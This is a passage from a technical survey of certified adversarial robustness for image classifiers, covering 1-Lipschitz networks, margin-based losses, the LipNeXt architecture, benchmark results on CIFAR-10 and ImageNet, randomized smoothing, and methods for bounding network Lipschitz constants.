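ReLU may not be the problem if the network has residual connections. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) studies residual ReLU layers that are essentially the convex potential layers (CPL) of the previous section. If W has a spectral norm of one, such a layer can compute x − 2Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b). For example, if W = (−1, 1)/√2, b = 0 and the input is (2, 5), then Wx is 3/√2, so the layer subtracts (−3, 3) and outputs (5, 2). A residual ReLU layer with one hidden unit can therefore compute MaxMin exactly. The theorem of Anil and colleagues does not apply, because the residual connection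 carries the signal past the ReLU.

Murari and colleagues prove that 1-Lipschitz residual networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Their first theorem doesn't limit width or depth, or constrain the norm of the input layer. It only requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz, which is hard to enforce in practice. The theorem doesn't cover existing residual designs, which constrain the input layer to norm one.

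Their second theorem fixes the width at the number of inputs plus three, which is 3,075 for a CIFAR-10 picture, and gives explicit constraints for every layer. But the construction needs specially constrained linear maps between the residual blocks, and these maps can stretch L2 distances even though the whole network cannot. For functions with several outputs, Murari and colleagues show that networks of the first kind can come arbitrarily close to any 1-Lipschitz function, but the approximating network may have a Lipschitz constant above one.

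These results make it less surprising that CPL, which uses ReLU internally, did so well in the comparison by Prach and colleagues. The results show what function a network could represent, but whether it learns that function in training depends largely on the loss.

### Losses that reward a margin

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives an image a score of 1.0 for the correct class and scores of 0.7 and 0.1 for two others. The margin is 0.3 and the certified radius is 0.3/√2, or about 0.21. Certifying a radius of 0.25 requires a margin of √2 · 0.25, or about 0.354.

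The Lipschitz-margin training of Tsuzuku and colleagues builds this requirement into the scores. For a desired radius c, it adds the required margin to every class except the correct one, y, and then applies the ordinary loss:

adjusted score of class i = Fᵢ(x) + √2 · c · L, for every i other than y

The rival classes' scores in the example rise to 1.054 and 0.454, so the picture counts as misclassified and the loss favours a larger margin. Tsuzuku and colleagues designed the method for networks without a fixed Lipschitz constant. They estimate L at every training step, which takes about as much computation as adding one picture to each batch. Training can then either raise the margin or lower L, whereas in a 1-Lipschitz network it can change only the margin. If c is far too large, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly stable but cannot distinguish between classes.

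The hinge loss uses the shortfall itself:

loss = max(0, √2 · L · ε − M)

where ε is the target radius and M is the margin. In the example, the loss is 0.354 − 0.3 = 0.054, and it drops to zero once the picture reaches the target. Anil and colleagues used a version that adds up the shortfalls against all rival classes. They found it more effective than Lipschitz-margin training for L-infinity robustness on MNIST.

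Prach and Lampert added a temperature t to the cross-entropy with an offset. In the notation of Brau and colleagues, the loss is

loss = t · cross-entropy(softmax((F(x) − m · e_y)/t), y)

Here, softmax turns scores into probabilities, and the m · e_y term subtracts the offset m from the correct class's score only. A typical offset is √2 · L · ε, the margin that the target radius requires.

The temperature determines which pictures training concentrates on. The loss pushes the correct score up with a force of 1 − p, where p is the softmax probability of the correct class after the offset. The table shows this force for three pictures in a two-class problem with an offset of 0.354.

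| Temperature | Misclassified, margin −0.5 | Just short of the target, margin 0.3 | Well past the target, margin 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

At a low temperature, the loss behaves much like the hinge loss, and images comfortably past the target have almost no effect on training. At a high temperature, all images affect training almost equally, which raises the average margin even if some images stay on the wrong side. Consistent with this, Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii and lower accuracy on unaltered images.

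### Certification as an extra class

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, turn certification into part of the classification. Their GloRo networks have one more class, "abstain", whose score is the highest that any rival could reach relative to the predicted class within the radius ε. In the form that Brau and colleagues give for the L2 norm,

abstain score = highest rival score + √2 · L · ε

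For the picture with scores 1.0, 0.7 and 0.1, a radius of 0.2 gives an abstain score of 0.7 + 0.283 = 0.983. This is below the correct class's score of 1.0, so the network certifies the picture. At a radius of 0.25, the abstain score is 1.054, and the network abstains. It starts to abstain at a radius of 0.21, which is the certified radius found earlier.

The basic formula of Leino and colleagues uses a separate Lipschitz constant for each class score and adds the constants of the predicted class and the rival. If both constants are 1 and the rival's score is 0.7, the abstain score at a radius of 0.2 is 0.7 + 2 · 0.2 = 1.1, which can exceed the predicted class's score and make the network abstain unnecessarily. Their tighter version bounds how fast the difference between the two scores can change.

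Training uses ordinary cross-entropy with the extra class included, and "abstain" is never the correct answer. The loss therefore penalises a picture that the network gets right but cannot certify. In the example at a radius of 0.25, adding the abstain class lowers the correct class's probability from 0.47 to 0.31. A second version of the loss separates accuracy from robustness:

loss = cross-entropy(F(x), y) + λ · KL(scores with abstain ‖ scores without)

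The KL term measures how much the abstain class changes the predicted probabilities, and λ is the term's weight. Leino and colleagues found that this version of the loss could certify more images.

The trained network can keep the abstain class and use it whenever a prediction has no certificate. Two inputs within 2ε of each other then receive the same answer unless the network abstains on at least one of them. This guarantee holds if the arithmetic is exact and L is a valid Lipschitz bound. Later checks found flaws in the original code.

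Hein and Andriushchenko argued that local Lipschitz bounds can certify far more than global ones. Leino and colleagues respond by proving that if local bounds certify a finite set of points for one classifier at radius ε, another classifier gives the same predictions on those points and certifies them all at the same radius with its global constant. Certified points of different classes must be more than 2ε apart, so the second classifier can place its boundary halfway between them and let its score grow steadily with distance from the boundary. The theorem covers only the points in the set, and Leino and colleagues warn that training may not find such a classifier.

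Two later losses change which rival classes and which pictures training concentrates on. EMMA, a 2023 extension of GloRo, adjusts the offset to each picture's runner-up class. Brau and colleagues explain that it requires the large radius against the class that is actually close, instead of against all classes equally. The logit-annealing loss, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), weakens the force on pictures whose margins comfortably exceed the target. These are the pictures in the last column of the table above, which still receive a force of 0.34 at temperature 1. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot raise every margin at once, so raising these further may leave smaller margins for pictures that still lack a certificate.

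### Can a 1-Lipschitz network be both accurate and robust?

Huster and colleagues suspected that representational limits could keep Lipschitz methods from solving harder problems. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022), in *Pay attention to your loss*, object that this confuses a network's scores with its decisions. Any ordinary network has some Lipschitz constant L, and dividing its scores by L gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same decision boundary, the same accuracy and the same true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

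For two classes, they also prove that, under mild conditions, any decision boundary is the zero set of a 1-Lipschitz function whose slope is one almost everywhere. This function is the signed distance to the boundary, like |x| − 1 in the earlier example, so its certificates are exact. If the two classes are some distance apart, a 1-Lipschitz network with sorting activations can separate them without error.

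Béthune and colleagues tested how complicated a boundary such networks can learn by training one to reproduce a Koch snowflake, a nearly fractal outline. They trained another on CIFAR-100 with random labels, which it memorised with 99.96% accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with the real labels, a small convolutional network reached 88.2% validation accuracy without residual connections, batch normalization or dropout.

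That is about seven points below the ordinary wide residual network in the Parseval experiments, which was larger and had a different design, so the gap does not measure how much the constraint lowers performance. The argument about boundaries is correct, and the random-label test supports it.

A certified radius can never exceed the true distance to the decision boundary. For the CIFAR-10 picture that Brau and colleagues examined, the ResNet-56 boundary was only about 0.07 away. A 1-Lipschitz network with the same boundary would be just as accurate, but it could certify a radius of at most 0.07 for that picture. A larger radius would require a different boundary, which may misclassify other pictures.

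The training pictures seem to be far enough apart for such a boundary. Huster and colleagues report that 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures are at an L2 distance of at least 4.58 from the nearest picture of another class, so a boundary halfway between would allow radii of about 2.29 for those pictures. But the function they construct to prove this puts a small cone around each training picture, and they expect it to do poorly on new pictures.

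Their trained networks were far from this limit. They penalised the product of the layer norms in an MNIST network with 500 hidden units. Strengthening the penalty increased the certified radii at first, but then lowered accuracy on unaltered digits and stopped improving the certificates. The same happened on the training data, so they attributed this to underfitting. These were ReLU networks with layer-by-layer bounds, so the activation may explain part of the problem.

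Béthune and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the loss. An unconstrained network can keep lowering its cross-entropy by enlarging its scores, and they prove that its Lipschitz constant grows without limit as the loss approaches zero. In one MNIST run, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed near 99%. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot keep enlarging its scores, so its loss stays well above zero even when its predictions are correct, which can make it look less capable than it is.

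Their cross-entropy multiplies the scores by a factor τ, which is 1/t in the formula above. Most software sets τ to 1, and they argue that this default partly explains the poor accuracy in earlier work. A large τ brings the result closer to the most accurate classifier. As τ approaches zero, training maximises the average signed margin instead, and they prove that the resulting classifier can be little better than guessing even when the classes do not overlap. In a toy problem where each class had a large cluster and a small one, a network trained with a low τ treated the small clusters as noise.

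They also tested a loss called HKR, which Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues introduced in 2021 and which combines the average margin with a hinge loss. For a label y of 1 or −1, the combined loss is

loss = −y · f(x) + α · max(0, m − y · f(x))

The first term rewards a large average margin, and α sets the weight of the hinge term. On CIFAR-10, they trained networks of 0.4 million parameters with this loss, the hinge loss and cross-entropy, varying the settings of each. With all three losses, settings that raised accuracy lowered robustness. The accuracy of a 1-Lipschitz network therefore depends on the loss settings as well as the architecture.

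The settings also affect how much training data the network needs. When Béthune and colleagues trained on between 2% and 100% of CIFAR-10, a low τ kept training and validation accuracy close together, but both levelled off early. A higher τ raised the maximum accuracy but required more images to close the gap between the two.

They also prove that a classifier that abstains when its margin is below a fixed m can learn from a finite amount of data, however large the network is, and conclude that enlarging the network doesn't risk overfitting. But their measure of how much data the classifier needs grows at least as fast as (1/m)^n, where n is the number of inputs. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 inputs, so the theorem gives no usable guarantee for them.

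## How much certified accuracy do image classifiers reach?

At an L2 radius of 36/255, the best 1-Lipschitz networks reach about 73% certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set when trained only on real images, and about 82% when also trained on generated ones. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the best figure is about 41%.

A radius of 36/255, about 0.14, is small. An attacker limited to this radius can change 1,296 of a picture's 3,072 numbers by one 8-bit step each, or a single number by 36 steps. But papers on Lipschitz networks have reported results at this radius for years, so their figures are easy to compare.

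### Five years of CIFAR-10 results

The table gives results without generated images, as Hu and colleagues compiled them. LiResNet is a residual network that estimates each block's Lipschitz constant by power iteration and penalises their product in the loss. BRONet, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, builds on LiResNet's architecture with the BRO layers and loss described earlier.

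| Network | Year | Parameters | Unaltered | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 2021 | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| LOT | 2022 | 18 million | 77.1% | 64.3% | 36.3% |
| AOL | 2022 | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 2023 | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 2024 | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 2025 | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
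| LipNeXt, small | 2026 | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, large | 2026 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |

Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by 11.8 percentage points from the Cayley network to the large LipNeXt, and accuracy on unaltered pictures rose by 10.4. Most of the progress came from classifying more pictures correctly, since the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly but cannot certify fell only from 13.2% to 11.8%.

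The ranking also depends on the radius. At 108/255, the AOL network from 2022 still has the highest certified accuracy, although it is the least accurate on unaltered images. The large LipNeXt does worse than the small one at this radius.

New layers probably explain little of the improvement; the architecture, loss and training data seem to matter more. Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of layer into the LiResNet architecture and trained each version with the same loss and generated images. All seven versions reached between 76.4% and 78.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. The Cayley version reached 77.7%, sixteen points more than the Cayley network of 2021, even though memory limits restricted it to half as many of these layers as the BRO version.

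### How LipNeXt works

LipNeXt has no convolutions, and it doesn't compute its weights from free parameters. Each of its blocks receives a grid of positions, with a list of channel values at every position, and does the following:

1. Add a learned number to each position, the same for all channels.
2. Multiply each position's list of values by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift some of the channels by one pixel.
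4. Multiply by Rᵀ, which reverses step 2, then by a second orthogonal matrix M, and add a fixed vector.
5. Apply an activation called β-Abs.

The first four steps preserve the distance between any two inputs, and the fifth cannot increase it.

The optimiser updates R and M with the truncated exponential described earlier. The number of terms it computes depends on the size of the update matrix A, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It stops at the A² term if the size is below 0.05, at A³ if it is below 0.25, and at A⁴ if it is below 1. For larger updates, it computes the full exponential.

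If A is a 2 × 2 matrix with 0.03 and −0.03 off the diagonal, stopping at A² stretches every vector by a factor of about 1.0000001. Ten thousand such updates would stretch vectors by 0.1%, and since each block multiplies by R, Rᵀ and M, a network of 32 blocks could end up with a Lipschitz constant of about 1.1. The polar correction after each epoch prevents this build-up. When Hu and colleagues left it out, the large network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

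LipNeXt also adapts Lookahead, a method that steadies training by regularly moving the weights to the midpoint between their current values and a saved copy. The midpoint of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal. For example, the average of the identity and a quarter turn shrinks every vector to 71% of its length. LipNeXt's optimiser instead adds up all the matrices A since the copy was saved and applies the exponential of half their sum to that copy. Without Lookahead, certified accuracy was 72.4%.

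### Why only shifts preserve distances

Step 3 is the only step that moves information between pixels. Many recent image networks do this with a depthwise convolution, which needs little computation because it gives each channel its own small kernel. Such a convolution preserves distances only if it does nothing but shift each channel and possibly flip its sign, because its kernel has to be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself.

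When a kernel (a, b, c) has nonzero a and c, shifting a copy by two positions leaves only one entry of each overlapping. The inner product of the kernel and its shifted copy is then the nonzero product a · c, so the condition fails. The same happens with any kernel that has two or more nonzero entries.

This argument assumes that the two copies do not also meet on the other side of the image, where the edges wrap around. On a ring of three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves all distances. Hu and colleagues state their theorem without this condition, but the condition holds whenever the grid is at least five pixels wide and the kernel is at most three pixels wide.

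LipNeXt therefore uses shifts directly, which need no parameters and almost no computation. One sixteenth of the channels move up by one pixel, equal shares move down, left and right, and the other three quarters stay in place. The matrix R is learned in training and determines which combinations of channels move. A value can travel only one pixel per block, so the network needs many blocks to relate distant parts of a picture.

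Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on the proportion of channels the network shifts. It dropped to 53.6% with no shifts and was 67.4% with every channel shifted. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel loses information about where each feature was.

Wrapping the edges around has the drawback of placing the left edge of the picture next to the right one. Filling the gap with zeros avoids this but discards the values that leave the grid. Zeros worked slightly better without the learned position numbers of step 1 (72.4% against 72.1%), but wrapping worked better with them (73.2% against 72.6%). This fits the researchers' hypothesis that zeros help mainly by marking where the edges are, which the position numbers do without discarding any values.

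### The activation and the pooling

β-Abs replaces a fixed share β of the channels with their absolute values and leaves the others alone. Its slope is always 1 or −1, so gradients keep their full length, unlike with ReLU.

With β = 0.5 and suitable rotations before and after, it can reproduce MaxMin. Take the pair (1, 4):

1. Rotate it by 45 degrees to get (−3, 5)/√2, which holds the difference and the sum.
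2. Take the absolute value of the first entry, which gives (3, 5)/√2.
3. Rotate back to get (4, 1), the sorted pair.

The default β of 0.75 did best on CIFAR-10, but the choice matters little. Certified accuracy was 72.7% with MaxMin and 72.5% with the absolute value of every channel.

After the last block, LipNeXt replaces each channel with its L2 norm over all positions. This pooling is 1-Lipschitz because the lengths of two vectors never differ by more than the distance between the vectors. When all of a channel's values grow in proportion, the norm changes by as much as the values do, measured in L2. Averaging would lose much of the margin, because the mean of the 64 values on an 8 × 8 grid can change at most one eighth as fast as the values, also measured in L2.

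### ImageNet and the effect of size

Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet models for radii of 36/255 and 1. They set the radius in the loss to 1.5 times the test radius. Each table cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, then certified accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3%, 37.6% | not reported |
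| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3%, 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

The largest LipNeXt certifies 8.2 points more than LiResNet at radius 1, with about forty times as many parameters. At radius 36/255, it is only half a point ahead of a BRONet less than a twentieth of its size, though the BRONet had two million generated images to train on. Even radius 1 is a modest requirement for large photographs. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers of a 224 × 224 picture, changes each by about two thirds of an 8-bit step.

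LipNeXt trains quickly for its size, partly because it is stable with 16-bit numbers. An epoch of ImageNet training took 17.8 minutes for its 2-billion-parameter model and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, adjusted to the same eight H100 processors. LiResNet sometimes overflowed at 16-bit precision, and BRONet's Fourier transforms require complex numbers, which current hardware handles less efficiently.

To see how model size affects robustness, the researchers trained models on 400 ImageNet classes and measured their certified accuracy at radius 1.

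| Approximate parameters | 32 blocks, increasing width | Width 2,048, increasing depth |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 22.9% (width 1,024) | 22.4% (8 blocks) |
| 128 million | 24.5% (width 1,456) | 24.7% (16 blocks) |
| 256 million | 26.2% (width 2,048) | 26.2% (32 blocks) |
| 512 million | 28.2% (width 2,896) | 26.9% (64 blocks) |
| 1 billion | 30.0% (width 4,096) | 26.8% (128 blocks) |

Each time the number of parameters was doubled by widening the network, the score rose by 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of the gains shrinking. Adding depth seemed to stop helping after 64 blocks.

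The result for depth is uncertain because the paper gives two figures for what appears to be the same configuration, 128 blocks with a width of 2,048. The depth experiment gives 26.8%, and a third experiment, which held the size at a billion parameters, gives 28.9%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If 28.9% is right, depth was still helping at 128 blocks, although the best result in the third experiment was 30.0%, with 32 blocks.

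Increasing model size alone will not make ImageNet classifiers robust soon. Going from one to two billion parameters on the full dataset raised certified accuracy at radius 1 by 1.3 points. If every further doubling added as much, it would take about 21 more doublings to certify half of the test images at that radius.

### What generated training images add

On CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images, certified accuracy eventually fell as LipNeXt models grew larger, even though their accuracy on unaltered images rose. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, where a network becomes robust around its training images but not around new ones.

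Training on images from a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images, raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt from 73.2% to 79.2% at radius 36/255, and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255. A model twice as large reached 81.7% and 55.8%, with 92.7% accuracy on unaltered images. BRONet gained a similar amount from four million generated images, rising from 70.6% to 78.3% at 36/255 and from 81.6% to 87.2% on unaltered images. On ImageNet, two million generated images added only 3.1 points.

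In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) measured the effect of real data by training on subsets of CIFAR-10 with total computation held fixed. Each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy at 36/255, far more than extra computation on the same data did.

That rate cannot continue indefinitely, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Going from 50,000 pictures to about four million is a little over six doublings. At five points per doubling, that would add more than 30 points, but BRONet gained less than eight. Prach and Lampert also found diminishing returns when they added generated images without enlarging their 1-Lipschitz models, and suggest that the lower quality of these images may be partly responsible. They point out that the generated images used for LiResNet were filtered with a model trained on 940 million pictures.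 LipNeXt used the same images, so its 81.7% depends indirectly on far more data than CIFAR-10 contains.

To show why robustness can need so much data, Prach and Lampert construct a problem in which accuracy is easy to learn and robustness is nearly impossible. For a training set of 50,000 examples, each input has 22 large coordinates, each either 1 or −1, and one tiny coordinate. An arbitrary rule assigns one of two labels to each of the 4.2 million combinations of large coordinates, and the sign of the tiny coordinate always matches the label. An ordinary classifier can rely on the tiny coordinate, but an attacker can erase it with a tiny change. A robust classifier has to learn the rule, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of the combinations. On the rest it does no better than chance, so its average robust accuracy stays below 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

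CIFAR-10 seems to have a milder version of this problem. The researchers split the pictures into 3,072 perpendicular directions and kept only the 16 along which the pictures vary most and the 2,560 along which they vary least. An ordinary network still classified 86% of test pictures correctly from what remained, but a 1-Lipschitz network certified only 35%. Much of the information that ordinary networks use is therefore too faint for a robust classifier to rely on.

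Prach and Lampert's other experiments count against the idea that 1-Lipschitz networks are too inflexible. The networks fit the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly, even at radius 1, but did much worse on new images. By changing only the loss, Prach and Lampert also trained the same architecture to reach either 93.2% accuracy with no certified accuracy at radius 36/255, or 76.8% accuracy with 61.7% certified accuracy at that radius.

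### Randomized smoothing is a Lipschitz method too

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the two leading ways to certify robustness in the L2 norm. Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise works with any base classifier. It adds noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and returns the class that the base classifier chooses most often across the noisy copies of the image.

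The base classifier may be as steep as it likes, but averaging over the noise makes the result smooth. Let p be the probability that the base classifier answers "cat" for a noisy copy of the picture. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ its density, the bell curve. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derive the certificate from a Lipschitz bound, which one can obtain as follows:

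1. Pick a direction in which to move the picture, and let z be the amount of noise in that direction, in units of σ. The slope of p is then 1/σ times the average of z over all noisy copies, counting z as zero wherever the answer is not "cat".
2. For a given p, this average is largest when the "cat" answers fall on the copies with the largest z. These are the copies with z above −t, where t = Φ⁻¹(p), and the average is then φ(t). So the slope of p is at most φ(t)/σ.
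3. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(t). By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) is at most φ(t)/σ · 1/φ(t) = 1/σ.

The transformed probability Φ⁻¹(p) is therefore (1/σ)-Lipschitz for any base classifier. As Brau and colleagues show, the certified radius follows from the usual division of a margin by a Lipschitz constant. If the two most likely classes have probabilities p_A and p_B, the gap between their transformed values shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, so

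certified radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10% for the top two classes, the radius is 0.64. For a radius of 1, the top class would need 97.7% of the votes if a single rival gets the rest. Doubling σ to 1 lowers this to 84%, but the base classifier then has to recognise images under noise as large as the whole range of pixel values.

No formula gives p_A for a deep network, so it has to be estimated by classifying many noisy copies of the picture. Hu and colleagues report that this usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per picture, compared with one for LipNeXt. The certificate can also be wrong, typically with a probability of up to 0.1%. At that error rate, even if all the copies get the same label, the certified radius is at most about 2.5σ with 1,000 copies and about 3.8σ with 100,000.

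In return, smoothing certifies more pictures at large radii. Salman and colleagues certified 56% of ImageNet test pictures at a radius of 127/255 (about 0.5) and 28% at radius 2. A certificate for one radius also covers every smaller radius, so their best result at radius 1 must be between 28% and 56%. LipNeXt's 22.4% is lower, although it came seven years later and the smoothed classifier was a ResNet-50, with roughly 25 million parameters. A pass through LipNeXt's two billion parameters takes much more computation than one through a ResNet-50, so LipNeXt's saving in computation is smaller than its saving in passes.

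Smoothing also did better on CIFAR-10. Without extra data, Salman and colleagues certified 58% of pictures at a radius of 0.5. Without generated images, LipNeXt certified at most 45.9% at a smaller radius of 108/255 (about 0.42). But smoothing papers usually test at most 1,000 pictures because certification is slow, and Salman and colleagues report the best of several classifiers at each radius.

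Newer versions clean up the noisy copies before classifying them. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports that diffusion models achieve the best results, using ready-made components. The cleaning step adds computation to each vote. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) combined a diffusion model with a large pre-trained classifier on ImageNet and ran certification on only 250 pictures, so an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of about three points. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that the denoiser may estimate the noise incorrectly, which hurts accuracy at larger radii, and trained the classifier to handle these errors.

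*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports making certification almost ten times as fast by calculating how the noise affects a locally linear approximation of the network. A strict guarantee would also have to account for the error in this approximation.

### How adversarial training compares

Adversarial training reaches higher robust accuracy than certified defences, but that accuracy is measured by attacking the models, not proved. Brau and colleagues put the best empirical robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 74%. The model that reached it trained on 300 million generated images and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The scaling study behind it predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many.

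The 74% is not comparable with LipNeXt's 81.7%, because the study limits the L-infinity norm of perturbations, while LipNeXt's figure uses the L2 norm. At the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255, a perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image can have an L2 norm of up to 1.74, about twelve times the 36/255 that LipNeXt certifies.

Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, provide a fairer comparison, using ResNet-18 models, the same dataset and the L2 norm throughout. Their own method adjusts the network's Lipschitz constant after each training epoch, lowering it if the network is overconfident on held-out images and raising it if the network is underconfident. An offset in the loss can then encourage larger margins.

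| Training | Unaltered | AutoAttack, radius 0.5 | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 0.3% | none |
| Adversarial | 87.0% | 61.9% | none |
| Lipschitz constant fixed at 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| LiST, no offset | 86.6% | 43.3% | 34.5% |
| LiST, offset of 3 | 76.9% | 53.0% | 63.1% |

Adversarial training beat LiST with an offset by about nine points under attack and ten on unaltered pictures. When LiST nearly matched its accuracy on unaltered pictures, adversarial training led by almost 19 points under attack. The last two columns use different radii, so the difference between them does not measure how loose the certificates are.

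These Lipschitz networks have much lower certified accuracy than the best ones. Without generated training images, LipNeXt certifies ten percentage points more than LiST at a radius of 36/255, but its paper reports no accuracy under attack. With generated training images, it certifies 55.8% of images at a radius of 0.42, so no attack of that size can lower its accuracy below 55.8%. The 61.9% reported for adversarial training at a radius of 0.5 is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy, because a different attack of the same size could lower it.

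## Where do Lipschitz guarantees fall short?

An image's certified radius is its margin divided by an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, so a bound that is ten times too high makes the radius ten times too small. For networks trained without a Lipschitz constraint, the usual bound is often too high by much more than a factor of ten.

### How loose is the product of layer constants?

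Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is impractical. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing it is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with a single hidden layer. The slope of such a network depends on which hidden units are on, and n units have up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations.

In very small cases, brute force can still come close to the true Lipschitz constant. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with only two inputs and searched a fine grid for the steepest slope. They compared the result with the product of the layers' spectral norms and with their own tighter bound, SeqLip.

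| Layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

Going from four layers to ten multiplied the product by almost 600 and the measured slope by less than three.

A network reaches the product only if the direction that one layer stretches most comes out pointing along the direction that the next layer stretches most. The ReLU between them can do little to help, since all it does is switch coordinates on or off. Scaman and Virmaux prove that if the two directions are random and the layer is wide, the best possible choice of switches leaves an overlap of only 1/π, or about 0.32. If every layer also stretches one direction far more than the others, a five-layer network has four such junctions, and the product is too high by a factor of about 100. SeqLip exploits this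 effect by examining neighbouring layers in pairs. On AlexNet it lowered the bound from 36 million to about 5.5 million, which is still useless for a certificate. (Szegedy and colleagues had obtained 793,000 with different weights.)

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes further reasons the product bound can exceed the true Lipschitz constant. One is dead units. If y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y), the product bound from x to z is a million, but the true constant is zero because y is never negative and z is therefore always zero. Another is arbitrary scaling. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change the network's output, but it can change the spectral norms of both layers. Rescaling this way can make any ReLU network's product bound arbitrarily large.

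### Bounding several layers at once

A tighter bound has to use what the activation does between the layers. Take the two-unit network for the absolute value, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which has a product bound of 2 and a true constant of 1. Suppose x changes by d, and the outputs of the two hidden units change by s₁ and s₂. The slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so each output moves in the same direction as its unit's input and no further:

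s₁(d − s₁) ≥ 0 and s₂(−d − s₂) ≥ 0

The network's output changes by s₁ + s₂, and multiplying out confirms that

d² − (s₁ + s₂)² = 2s₁(d − s₁) + 2s₂(−d − s₂) + (d − s₁ + s₂)²

Nothing on the right can be negative. The output therefore never changes by more than d, and the bound is exactly 1.

In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) automate this kind of proof for networks of any depth. Their method, LipSDP, searches for multipliers for the inequalities (both were 2 in the example) that prove the smallest possible constant. This search is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve to its global optimum. One version uses one multiplier per layer, and a more accurate version uses one per hidden unit.

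A third version adds inequalities for pairs of units but, unlike the other two, does not give valid bounds. In *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) give a two-unit network that closely follows a cosine curve, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1. The pairwise version accepts any positive number as a bound for this network, however small. It wrongly treats the difference between two units as a single unit. Suppose one ReLU's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's rises from 0 to 1. The first input rises further, but only the second output rises. Fazlyab and colleagues had reported that the pairwise bounds almost matched a simple lower bound on the constant. Because the pairwise bounds can be too low, that closeness is not evidence that they are accurate.

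The main drawback of methods based on LipSDP is computation time. With one multiplier per unit, LipSDP took 5 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 units and 735 seconds for one of 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues handled 500 layers of 100 units in about 12 minutes, but only by splitting the network into five-layer pieces and multiplying their bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of multiplying the layers' norms. Later methods split the problem better, but *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that methods based on LipSDP generally scale much less well than the product of norms.

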